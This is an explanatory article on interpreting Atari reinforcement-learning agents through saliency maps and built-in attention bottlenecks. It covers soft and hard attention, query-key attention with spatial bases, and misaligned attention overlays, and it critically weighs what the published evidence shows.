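# Glimpses and attention bottlenecks as a way to interpret reinforcement learning policies

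## Why restrict what an agent can see

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward from time to time, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. These agents can learn video games from only the pixels on the screen, and often play them better than people do. They choose their moves with a neural network made up of a million or so numbers, and a person inspecting those numbers can't tell what in the picture led to a given move.

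An attention bottleneck is a part of the network that lets only a small, selected share of the visual input through to the part that chooses actions. Designers include it in the hope that an observer who can see the selected share can see what the agent used to decide. Whether this works depends on how the network processes an image.

### From a frame to an action

Most of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Pong, one of the simplest, shows two paddles, a ball and the score on a grid of 210 × 160 coloured pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used an agent small enough to trace from input to output.

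Preprocessing removes the frame's colour, halves its resolution and crops its margins, leaving an 80 × 80 grid of brightness values. The agent then passes this grid through four convolutional layers. Each layer slides 32 small filters, three cells wide and three high, over its input and records how well each filter matches the pattern at each position. The filters move two cells at a time, so every layer halves the grid's width and height. The last layer outputs a feature map of 5 × 5 cells with 32 numbers in each.

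The receptive field of a cell in the feature map is the area of the image that can influence that cell. It grows with depth, from 3 × 3 pixels after one layer to 7 × 7, 15 × 15 and finally 31 × 31, about 15% of the frame. The centres of neighbouring fields are 16 pixels apart, so the fields overlap by almost half. Each cell therefore summarises a broad neighbourhood with blurry edges rather than a separate tile of the image.

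One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. This is an example of partial observability, where the agent's observation leaves out information it needs to choose the best action. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes two common remedies: feeding in the last few frames together, or giving the network a recurrent memory, an internal state that carries information from one step to the next. The Pong agent's recurrent memory is a 256-unit LSTM (long short-term memory), which combines the 800 numbers of the feature map with what it kept from earlier frames. A bottleneck increases the demand on memory, because an agent that receives only a few patches of the current frame has to remember the rest.

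A final layer turns the state of the memory into one raw score, or logit, for each possible action, plus one extra number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the agent draws its action from them. This whole rule, from observations to action, is the policy. The extra number is the value estimate, the agent's prediction of the reward it will collect from now on. In symbols, the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

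$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. Greydanus and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

Training starts from random weights. The learning algorithm makes actions more probable when the stretch of play containing them earns more reward than the value estimate predicted, and less probable when it earns less. It also corrects the value estimate towards the reward received. Reward is the only training signal, and it is sparse. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a randomly acting Pong agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to see a reward. Nobody tells the network that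 the ball matters, so the policy can come to depend on any visual cue that reliably goes with reward, including cues no human player would think of using.

Those cues are hard to identify afterwards because the network never excludes any part of the image. All 25 cells of the feature map feed all 256 units of the memory through more than a million weights, and the memory mixes their input with traces of earlier frames.

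Watching the agent play doesn't help much either. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent, and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents got hint pixels with random values, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell from behaviour alone which ones were using the hints.

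### Explaining an agent after training

The usual remedy is a saliency map, which is computed after training and shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Greydanus and colleagues compute theirs by perturbation. They blur one spot in the current frame, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes.

Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$ and $A(I_t)$ a blurred copy of it. A mask $M(i,j)$ is close to 1 at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 over a few pixels. The perturbed frame blends the two images, with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication:

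$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j).$$

If the ball is at $(i,j)$, this smears it out and leaves the network less certain of its position. The saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the logits $\pi_u$:

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is that sequence with only the last frame perturbed. Suppose blurring the ball changes the logits for up, down and stay from 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5. The changes are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Their squares add up to 1, and half of that gives the spot a score of 0.5. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame and gives a heat map to lay over the game. Doing the same for the value estimate gives a second map, which often looks quite different.

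In the hint-pixel test, the maps clearly separated the cheating agents from the controls in all three games, and in a small survey they helped non-experts do the same. But this test is close to the easiest possible, because it has a single decisive cue in a fixed place. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that it is also the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, which they could do because they had added the feature themselves. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows what a correct map would show. Maier and colleagues have since rebuilt the Atari console as a fully known program that works with gradient-based explanation methods. Those methods' explanations of the console can now be checked against the program, but a trained agent remains as opaque as before.

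Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* that saliency cannot reveal decisions that depend on something being absent from the frame. For example, a ship in Space Invaders might hold its position because no bullet is coming from above. Blurring the empty black space above the ship leaves it black, so the agent's output doesn't change and the saliency map doesn't highlight that space.

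Memory causes a similar problem. Just before a winning shot in Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found their agent's saliency concentrated on its own paddle, with almost none on the ball. They attributed this to the game being deterministic, which means the agent hardly needs to check the ball frame by frame. Their method blurs only the current frame, so the ball can score near zero even when the agent is using its memory of the ball's course to move the paddle. They also perturbed the memory itself, shrinking its state by 1%, and the policy reacted most strongly right before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

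*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts saliency methods into three families: perturbation; gradient methods, which calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in each pixel; and relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the layers. Different methods can produce diverging maps of the same agent, so it can be unclear which map to believe. Object size, colour and edges also affect the results.

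### Building the restriction into the agent

Mott and colleagues proposed making attention an explicit bottleneck inside the agent instead. The attention map, which overlays the attention weights or selected regions on the frame, then shows a step the network carried out in choosing its action, rather than an estimate made from outside. The map is available for every frame without extra computation.

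Such bottlenecks take three main forms. In the first, the network gives every location of the feature map a weight and passes on only the weighted sum. In the second, it divides the frame into patches, scores them, and keeps only the few that score highest. In the third, the agent sees through a movable artificial retina, sharp at the centre and often coarser around it, and a gaze policy chooses where to point it next.

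Weighting is soft attention and outright selection is hard attention, and the difference matters a good deal for interpretation. A soft attention layer computes

$$a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the content of location $(i,j)$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the result, so gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can adjust the attention along with everything else. The price is that the softmax function, which usually produces the weights, never outputs an exact zero. On a grid of 500 cells, one bright cell might hold 90% of the weight while the other 499, which look black on the map, share a tenth of it.

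Hard attention keeps some locations and discards the rest, so the discarded content contributes nothing. But a small change to a patch's score usually has no effect unless it moves the patch into or out of the selection, and gradient descent gets no useful signal from such an abrupt change. Designers of hard attention have to train the selection another way or work around this problem.

The location of the bottleneck also matters. Echchahed and Castro distinguish attention over feature maps from attention applied directly to the image. Attention applied to the image can remove a pixel entirely, but each cell of a feature map already combines information from its whole receptive field. A single bright cell can therefore carry information from well beyond the spot where the map displays it. When information from unattended parts of the image reaches the decision, it is called leakage.

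*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, including 32 that explain an agent's actions with saliency maps. Of these, 15 get the map from an attention mechanism, 10 from perturbation and 7 from gradients. The survey separates them from a more ambitious line of work, in which the policy itself takes a readable form, such as a set of rules or a decision tree (54 works), or a readable model imitates an opaque one (34). This separation seems right for attention, because a bottleneck narrows what goes into the decision, but the network that turns this input into an action is usually as hard to read as any other. By the survey's count, only 55 of 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method, so direct evidence on whether built-in attention is better than a saliency map is limited.

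### Three claims an attention map may support

Someone who looks at a bright patch on a game frame can conclude any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. Exclusion: what lies outside the attended region did not affect the action.
2. Use: what lies inside the region did affect it.
3. Reason: the region shows why the agent acted as it did.

To test exclusion, one changes the input outside the attended region, keeps the input inside it and the agent's memory fixed, and checks that the action probabilities don't change. Hard attention on pixels nearly guarantees exclusion, but if the network examined the whole frame to choose its patches, the choice can carry information about what it discarded. For soft attention, exclusion has to be tested empirically. Mott and colleagues set all weights below a tenth of the maximum to zero and found broadly similar scores on the four games they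 tried. That is encouraging, but a steady score is weaker evidence than an unchanged action, since an agent can play differently and do equally well. Exclusion is also easy to satisfy if the region is large, and a map that highlighted the entire frame would satisfy it perfectly but be useless.

Testing whether an agent uses what it attends to requires the opposite intervention, a change inside the attended region that should alter what the agent does. Mott and colleagues pasted a picture of an enemy fish into frames of the game Seaquest, and the agent attended to it, turned and fired. Beylier and colleagues, who argue that attention profiles alone cannot establish use, ran a larger comparison in Breakout, where the player breaks a wall of bricks with a ball. They measured attention with saliency maps, but the same reasoning applies. Agents trained with two of the four algorithms they compared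 placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while agents trained with the other two placed about 20% there. Recolouring the bricks eliminated nearly all of the first group's reward during training but did not harm the second group. Recolouring the score display and the wall above, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect on either group.

An agent can pass both tests and still act for a reason that the map does not show. Delfosse and colleagues found a case in Pong, where saliency maps of well-trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which are what a sensible player would watch. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it play as before, the agents dropped to the level of random play. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights are more than 99% correlated, and the agents had apparently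 learned to place their own paddle by the opponent's instead of by the ball. The researchers discovered this through a different kind of agent, whose policy they had converted into a decision tree that relied on the distance between the two paddles. The saliency maps had correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but people had misread this as the agent keeping an eye on its opponent.

Testing a reason therefore means changing the game so that rival explanations predict different behaviour. Hiding a paddle is a somewhat blunt test, since the agent never saw such frames in training and might be confused for that reason alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner test, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, and reports that altering the opponent's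 behaviour also makes performance drop. The paper introduces over 200 such variations across the Atari games, most of them simplifications, so that a harder task could not explain a fall in score. Human players who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes were tested on 15 of these variations and improved on 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard pixel-based agents compared, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

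## Agents that weight parts of the image: soft attention

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) describes an early soft-attention agent for Atari games that came out of a 2015 hackathon. The agent builds on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), with which Google DeepMind had reached human-level play on a range of Atari games. DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available ones afterwards. It normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. The new agent adds an LSTM memory to DQN and places an attention layer in front of the LSTM.

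Their convolutional layers turn an 84 × 84 greyscale frame into a 7 × 7 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. A small attention network scores every cell $i$ from two inputs, the cell's content $v_t^i$ and the state of the memory after the previous frame, $h_{t-1}$. A softmax turns the scores into weights $g$, and the memory receives only the weighted sum:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{49} g(v_t^i, h_{t-1})\, v_t^i.$$

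This replaces 12,544 numbers with 256. It also halves the size of the network, from about 1.69 million adjustable weights to 845,000, largely because no layer has to read the whole grid any more. The team compared the agent with DQN and with a recurrent version of DQN that has no attention. These are the best average game scores that each reached:

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders | Tutankham | Gopher |
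|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 241 | 1,284 | 916 | 197 | 1,976 |
| Recurrent, no attention | 72 | 1,421 | 571 | 181 | 3,512 |
| Soft attention | 11 | 7,263 | 650 | 197 | 5,356 |
| Hard attention | 20 | 3,005 | 558 | 128 | 2,510 |

The attention maps looked sensible. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with a limited air supply, the bright region covered the oxygen gauge when air ran low and moved to the submarine as it rose to the surface. In Breakout, it lay along the path of the ball. But the Breakout agent scored only 11 points, compared with 241 for DQN, so an agent can attend to what a good player would watch and still play badly. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the memory on sequences that were too short. Lengthening the sequences from 4 steps to 10 improved the score a little, but the agent remained well behind DQN.

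The hard-attention variant draws a single cell at random, with the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that cell. The team trained this choice by trial and error, making a location more probable when more reward than expected followed. This training was not enough on its own, so the team started the convolutional layers from those of the trained soft agent and used the soft weighted sum instead of a single cell half the time. The agent never learned that the submarine has to surface for air.

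### Keys, values and positions

Four years later, Mott and colleagues kept the weighted sum but changed how the agent computes the weights. In their agent, a vision core turns each frame into a grid of features. A policy core, an LSTM with 256 units, sends queries to that grid, receives short summaries and chooses the action.

The vision core takes the full colour frame, 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each. Two convolutional layers reduce it to a grid of 27 × 20 cells, 540 in all. Each cell responds to a window of 20 × 20 pixels, and neighbouring windows start 8 pixels apart. A convolutional LSTM then gives each cell its own memory, which it updates from that cell and its immediate neighbours. The memory lets a cell register movement as well as appearance, but it can also hold information from outside the cell's 20-pixel window.

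The result is 128 numbers per cell, which the agent splits into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. This value is unrelated to the value estimate. The agent uses the keys to decide which cells to read, and then reads the values of those cells.

A weighted sum has an awkward property, which is that it throws away location. If a fish and the weight on it both moved from the left of the grid to the right, the sum would come out the same, and the policy core could not tell the two frames apart. Mott and colleagues solve this by attaching a fixed set of position numbers to every cell, which they call a spatial basis. Each number is a product of two waves, one running down the grid and one across it. For a grid of $h$ rows and $w$ columns, a typical one is

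$$S_{i,j,(u,v)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of the cell and $u$ and $v$ set how fast each wave oscillates. With four even waves (cosines) and four odd ones (sines) in each direction, there are 8 × 8 = 64 such numbers. They never change during training or play. The agent appends them to both the key and the value, which brings the key $K_{i,j}$ to 72 numbers and the value $V_{i,j}$ to 184.

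### From query to answer

A query is a list of 72 numbers, the same length as a key. The agent produces four of them at every step by feeding the state of the policy core through a small fully connected network $Q_\psi$:

$$q^1,\dots,q^4 = Q_\psi\big(s_{\mathrm{LSTM}}(t-1)\big).$$

The agent computes its queries from the previous step's state, before it processes the current frame. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention, because the queries depend on what the agent has been doing rather than on what has just appeared. In a bottom-up design, the image alone determines which regions get weight.

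Each query $q^n$ then goes through three operations. An inner product compares it with the key of every cell, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

$$\tilde{A}^n_{i,j} = \sum_{l} q^n_l\, K_{i,j,l}.$$

A softmax over all 540 cells converts these scores into weights:

$$A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i',j'})}.$$

These weights form the attention map. Finally, the agent takes the weighted sum of the cells' values, which gives the answer vector:

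$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j}\, V_{i,j,c}.$$

Mott and colleagues use the term "attention head" for a query together with its map and answer. The policy core receives the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. It uses these to update its memory and produce the action probabilities and the value estimate. Gradient descent trains the whole network at once from the game's reward.

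### One query worked by hand

For a simplified example, suppose a frame from Seaquest is divided into two rows and two columns, with a fish at the top right, the player's submarine at the bottom left and water in the other two cells. Each key has just one content number, which training has made high for enemies, and two position numbers from the formula above. The first position number, with $u=1$ and $v=0$, is 1 for the top row and 0 for the bottom row. The second, with $u=0$ and $v=1$, is 1 for the left column and 0 for the right.

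For example, the query $(2, 0, 0)$ uses only the content number, so it matches an enemy at any position. The fish scores $2 \times 2 = 4$. Exponentiating the four scores gives 1, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 59.3, and dividing each by this total gives the weights.

| Cell | Contents | Key (content, top, left) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Water | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Top right | Fish | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.920 |
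| Bottom left | Submarine | 0.5, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.046 |
| Bottom right | Water | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.017 |

Now suppose the value of each cell has one content number, 5 for the fish, 1 for the submarine and 0 for water, followed by the same two position numbers. The content part of the answer is $0.920 \times 5 + 0.046 \times 1 \approx 4.65$. The top-row part is $0.017 + 0.920 \approx 0.94$, and the left-column part is $0.017 + 0.046 \approx 0.06$. The query was about content, but the answer, $(4.65, 0.94, 0.06)$, also includes a location, and the policy core can use this to detect a fish at the top right.

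Conversely, the query $(0, 4, -4)$ ignores content and favours cells that are in the top row and not in the left column. It puts 96% of the weight on the top-right cell, whatever that cell contains. The content part of the answer is then about 4.8 if the fish is there and close to 0 if it isn't. An agent can use such a query to check that a place is empty, which is the kind of decision that a saliency map misses.

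The maps also don't show whether a bright region matches the query well or is only the best of several poor matches. If the fish in the example swims away, the first query's weights must still add up to 1. The submarine now gets 48% and each patch of water 17%, so the submarine appears bright on the map even though it matches the query poorly.

The other limit is that averaging can give different arrangements the same position numbers. For example, two identical fish at the top left and bottom right would give 0.5 and 0.5, and so would two at the top right and bottom left. The full basis can separate these cases because it includes products of waves. With $u=1$ and $v=1$, the position number is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 0.5 for the first pair of fish and 0 for the second. With 64 position numbers, the policy core can distinguish many such arrangements, though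 with limited precision.

### How much gets through

The vision core produces 540 × 120 = 64,800 content numbers per frame. Each head returns 184 numbers, 120 for content and 64 for position. The four heads together return 736 numbers, of which 480 carry content, a 135-to-1 reduction in content. The reduction is mainly spatial, because each head compresses the content of all 540 cells into 120 numbers, the same size as one cell's content.

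That gives the agent a strong incentive to concentrate its weights. If a head spread its attention evenly, its answer would average the entire screen, and a ball a few pixels wide would contribute only about one part in 540. Mott and colleagues rely on this incentive when they interpret their maps, and they report that the weights in unattended areas are very close to zero.

An agent can get around this, as they acknowledge in an appendix. The sum mixes locations but keeps the 120 content numbers separate. If one number responds only to the player and another only to enemies, the sum can carry information about both even when the query spreads its weight evenly. In sample frames from Ms Pacman and Space Invaders, some heads had sharply peaked weights while others were diffuse. A sharp head is easy to interpret, but a diffuse one may carry useful information about the whole screen even though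 its map highlights nothing in particular.

### Scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and compared it with two agents that had no attention bottleneck. Both of these used a deeper convolutional network than the attention agent. One passed the network's output directly to the policy, and the other put an LSTM in between. The scores are human-normalised, so 0% matches random play and 100% matches a reference human player.

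| | Attention | No attention, no memory | No attention, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all games | 407.1% | 284.5% | 45.0% |
| Mean of all games | 1,649.0% | 1,479.5% | 1,222.0% |
| Amidar | 1,138.9% | 50.9% | 2.7% |
| Berzerk | 1,844.3% | 39.8% | 353.6% |
| Seaquest | 546.5% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| Battle Zone | 2.1% | 151.9% | 216.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5,885.2% | 8,622.1% |
| Kangaroo | 0.6% | 178.9% | 174.1% |
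| Tennis | 0.7% | 307.4% | 153.5% |

These results were strong by the standards of 2019 and showed that an agent with such a narrow view could still play well, but they don't show that attention makes agents better. The attention agent scored higher than the agent without memory on 26 games, lower on 26 and the same on five. The LSTM agent looks like a weak baseline, since it scored below 10% on 20 of the 57 games. On Pong it scored 2.0% while the other two agents both scored 118.1%, which looks more like failed training than a fair measure of what an agent with memory can do.

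The results for the four games at the bottom of the table are puzzling. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) argued that the attention agent should never do much worse than an ordinary one, because it could always learn to spread its attention evenly. Mott and colleagues answered in their published reply that spreading attention evenly doesn't make the agent equivalent to an ordinary one, because it averages the whole image together and the agent loses the local detail it needs.

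They also suspected a problem with learning from delayed rewards. To learn that an object matters, the agent has to already be attending to it when the reward arrives. Otherwise the object has barely influenced the action, so training has little basis for connecting the object with the reward. This seems plausible for an agent that starts with random queries, but they did not test it.

Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps indicated why the agent failed on games such as Chopper Command and James Bond. That would have been a good test of the maps' practical value, since explanations are most useful when an agent fails. The reply gives the general reasons above without using the maps.

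### Where the queries come from

Mott and colleagues thought the top-down queries were essential, and they trained two altered agents to test this. In the first, the four queries were lists of numbers learned during training and identical at every step of play. The second had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key. In both, the vision core alone determined the attention map. All agents trained on seven games for two billion steps each.

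| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median was 541.1% with top-down queries and about 274% for each of the altered agents. The two lower medians match because the middle game of the seven was Enduro for both altered agents, and all three agents scored the same on that racing game. The results for individual games are more informative. The agent with top-down queries scored clearly higher on five of the seven, usually by a factor of about two or more.

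On Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored about 50 times as much as the one with top-down queries. Mott and colleagues explain that enemies in Seaquest appear in a very specific pattern, so the agent has little need to adjust its queries as it plays. But the same top-down design scored 546.5% in the main comparison and only 28.2% in this one. Results on this game evidently vary widely between training runs, which the pattern of enemies doesn't explain. The fixed-query agent still beats the better of the two top-down runs, so the exception is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

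A NeurIPS reviewer objected that top-down queries both carry information about the state of play and change over time, and that either property could explain the higher scores. The reviewer proposed a further comparison, using an attention mask that changes over time on a fixed schedule. Mott and colleagues did not run it. They argued that the altered agents could already vary their attention over time, because the convolutional LSTM in the vision core has a memory. That memory can't carry information quickly across the screen, since each cell is connected only to its neighbours. They attributed the benefit to queries that draw on an overall view of the game.

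### What the maps showed

In most games the brightest regions were where a human player would expect them, on the player's own character, enemies and power-ups. The agent also attended to the displayed score. The score doesn't help with steering or shooting, but Mott and colleagues note that it matters for the value estimate, which the same policy core produces. A bright region can therefore reflect the agent's prediction of future reward and have little to do with its next move. When they computed saliency maps for the agent in Ms Pacman, one head's attention resembled the map for the policy and another's resembled the map for the value estimate.

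In Ms Pacman and Alien, which are maze games seen from above, the agent's attention ran along the corridors ahead of the character. When this trail of attention met a ghost, another trail appeared along a different route or the character took a different route. Mott and colleagues interpret this as planning, in which the agent scans possible paths and chooses one that is safe or rewarding.

In games with balls or bullets, they found what they call trip wires. In Breakout, attention first spread over the area around the ball and then narrowed to a spot on its path. When the ball crossed that spot, the agent began to move the paddle towards it. In Space Invaders, two spots travelled with the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. The spots were far enough from the player to leave time to react. The where-query in the worked example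 makes this kind of behaviour possible, because the agent can watch an empty place until something enters it.

Mott and colleagues could also separate the two kinds of query, which they call "what" and "where". The score of a cell is a sum over content numbers and position numbers, so it splits cleanly into two parts:

$$\text{what}_{i,j} = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{content}} q_l\, K_{i,j,l}, \qquad \text{where}_{i,j} = \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{position}} q_l\, S_{i,j,l}.$$

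They colour a cell red when the what-part is larger, blue when the where-part is larger and white when the two are equal. The colour reaches full strength when the difference is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, which means one part raises the cell's weight ten times as much as the other. The fish in the worked example has a what-part of 4 and a where-part of 0, so it would be bright red.

The clearest example is Enduro, where one head scanned the horizon using a query that mixed content and position until a car appeared, then tracked the car mostly by content. A second head watched the stretch of road just ahead of the player's car, mostly by position, as a trip wire that moves with the car. Another followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content. The queries show whether a region is bright because of what is there or because of where it is, which an ordinary saliency map cannot do.

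The names "trip wire" and "planning" imply causes of the agent's actions that the observed patterns don't establish. Mott and colleagues found the patterns by watching frames and videos, and they don't report how often a trip wire preceded a reaction or how often attention to a corridor preceded a move into it. The maps show attention on the ball's path before the paddle moves, but this would also happen if the agent tracked where the ball was about to be and moved for some other reason. Establishing that the crossing triggers the movement would require making the ball appear beyond the wire without crossing it, or shifting the wire and checking whether the paddle moves earlier or later.

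### The injected fish

Mott and colleagues did run one such intervention, the Seaquest test with the pasted-in fish. They wanted evidence that what the agent attends to directly influences its actions. Enemies in Atari games arrive at regular times in regular formations, so an agent could score well by memorising a routine, and its attention could follow the enemies without affecting what it did.

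The fish entered from the left at the beginning of an episode, when no fish ever appears there in the real game, so the agent had not seen this in training. The fish existed only as pixels in the image, so it couldn't harm the submarine and torpedoes couldn't destroy it.

The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The torpedo had no effect, so the fish was still on the screen. The agent then turned back and fired again.

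The second shot is the strongest evidence that the agent is reacting to the fish, because a memorised routine would be unlikely to include a return to a target that should have been dead. The attention mechanism also explains how the agent reacts so quickly. The agent fixes its queries before it sees a frame, but a query for enemies will match a fish's key wherever the fish appears, so the attention map can change in that same frame.

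One of the NeurIPS reviewers found the test extremely convincing, and it is good evidence that the agent responds to enemies as such and doesn't merely follow a script. It is more limited as evidence about the attention map. Mott and colleagues describe a single sequence with one kind of object in one game, and they give no success rate over repeated trials. They also did not show the fish to their agents without attention, which might well have turned and fired too. If so, the test would show something about how well agents generalise after training but little about the benefit of attention.

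A stricter test would leave the fish in the frame and set the attention weights on its cells to zero. If the agent then ignored the fish, the effect must have passed through the bright region. Pasting in a harmless shape of the same size would also help show whether the agent recognises an enemy or fires at any new object. Of the three claims, the fish test supports use, for one object on one occasion. It doesn't address exclusion, and it only begins to address the reason for the action.

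Echchahed and Castro later credited the design with better generalisation and adaptability to unseen game configurations, but the original paper's only evidence for unseen configurations is this one fish. There have also been few independent checks. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the agent for a reproducibility challenge and published the code, but the write-up explains the architecture and reports no scores.

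### A map that lines up with the image

Mott and colleagues designed a new agent around attention. In the same year, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) took a less drastic approach in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, inserting an attention module into the image-processing layers of an existing agent. In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) took the same approach. They used Nikulin and Ianina's agent as their baseline and objected that its bright spots often miss the objects they are supposed to mark.

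The cause is the overlap between convolutional filters. Suppose filters 8 pixels wide move 4 pixels at a time across an image 84 pixels wide. They fit in 20 positions, so the feature map has 20 columns. To display attention, the usual practice is to stretch those 20 columns over the 84 pixels, which gives each one a strip 4.2 pixels wide. But each column responded to 8 pixels, and the strip doesn't coincide with them. The last column covers pixels 76 to 83, while its strip begins at 79.8, so an object at the left edge of its window appears almost 4 pixels too far to the right. In general, for filters of width $L$ that move $S$ pixels at a time over an image of width $W$, the displacement of a point $l$ pixels into the window of column $m$ is

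$$D = (mS + l) - \left(m + \frac{l}{L}\right)c, \qquad c = \frac{S}{1 + (S-L)/W},$$

where $c$ is the width of the displayed strip. This is a rearranged form of Pham and Cangelosi's formula. If the filters don't overlap, $S = L$, so $c = L$ and the displacement is zero everywhere.

Overlap also lets one object register in several cells. In the 2019 agent, windows of 20 pixels start 8 pixels apart, so a pixel away from the edges falls inside two or three windows along each axis, and therefore in four to nine cells. A head can read the object from any of them. This would explain why, as Pham and Cangelosi point out, one head's attention in Space Invaders sits above and to the left of the enemies and another's sits below and to the left. Both heads may well be reading the enemies correctly while the overlay puts the bright spots slightly out of place. This error is misleading only when two sprites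 are close together.

Their Interpretable Feature Extractor avoids the problem by starting with filters that don't overlap. The main version takes the last four greyscale frames at 84 × 84 pixels. According to the layer sizes that Pham and Cangelosi give, a first layer reads separate squares of 3 × 3 pixels and a second combines its output in separate squares of 2 × 2. The result is a 14 × 14 grid in which every cell corresponds to its own 6 × 6 block of pixels and to nothing else. Two fully connected layers then reduce the feature list $z_i$ of each cell to one score $e_i$, and a softmax over the 196 cells turns the scores into a single attention mask:

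$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{196}\exp(e_k)}, \qquad z_i^{\text{masked}} = \alpha_i z_i.$$

The weighted cells keep their places in the grid and pass through ordinary overlapping convolutional layers before reaching the part of the agent that chooses the action. The main version has no queries or recurrent memory. Its attention is what Mott and colleagues call bottom-up, because only the image determines the mask. The input contains four frames, so a moving ball leaves a short bright trail.

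The second formula multiplies the cells by their weights but never adds them together. If the mask were completely even, every cell's values would shrink to 1/196 of their size, and the later layers could scale them back up without losing information. In the 2019 agent, an even map destroys the layout of the screen, which pushes the agent to focus. Here, a dark cell still passes on its content in its own place, but scaled down. The mask is precise about location, but it isn't a bottleneck in the same sense, and it gives less assurance that the agent ignored the dark areas. Pham and Cangelosi do not discuss this consequence or test it by removing cells with low weights.

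Their module did not lower the agent's score. They built it into a fast variant of Rainbow, a successor to DQN, and trained the agent on 57 games for 50 million frames each.

| Image-processing layers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 139.75% | 922.43% |
| Overlapping filters with attention | 145.99% | 955.48% |
| Separate cells with attention, no overlapping layers | 133.52% | 896.16% |
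| Interpretable Feature Extractor | 157.21% | 944.36% |

The paper labels these two columns the other way round, almost certainly by mistake, because a few Atari games with very high scores always pull the mean far above the median. For example, the Rainbow variant that the paper builds on had a median of 205.7% and a mean of 1,174.2% on 53 games in Schmidt and Schmied's *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021). With the columns labelled as they are here, the Interpretable Feature Extractor has the best median of the four and the second-best mean, but the differences are small.

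Pham and Cangelosi also report that it beat the 2019 agent, with a median of 1,549.7% against 1,513.4% and a mean of 1,969.8% against 1,796.6%. This comparison covers only six games (Pong, Space Invaders, Boxing, Ms Pacman, Defender and Breakout), and the 2019 agent had not collapsed on any of them. They did not retrain the 2019 agent because they lacked its code, and their figures for it match the averages of its published scores.

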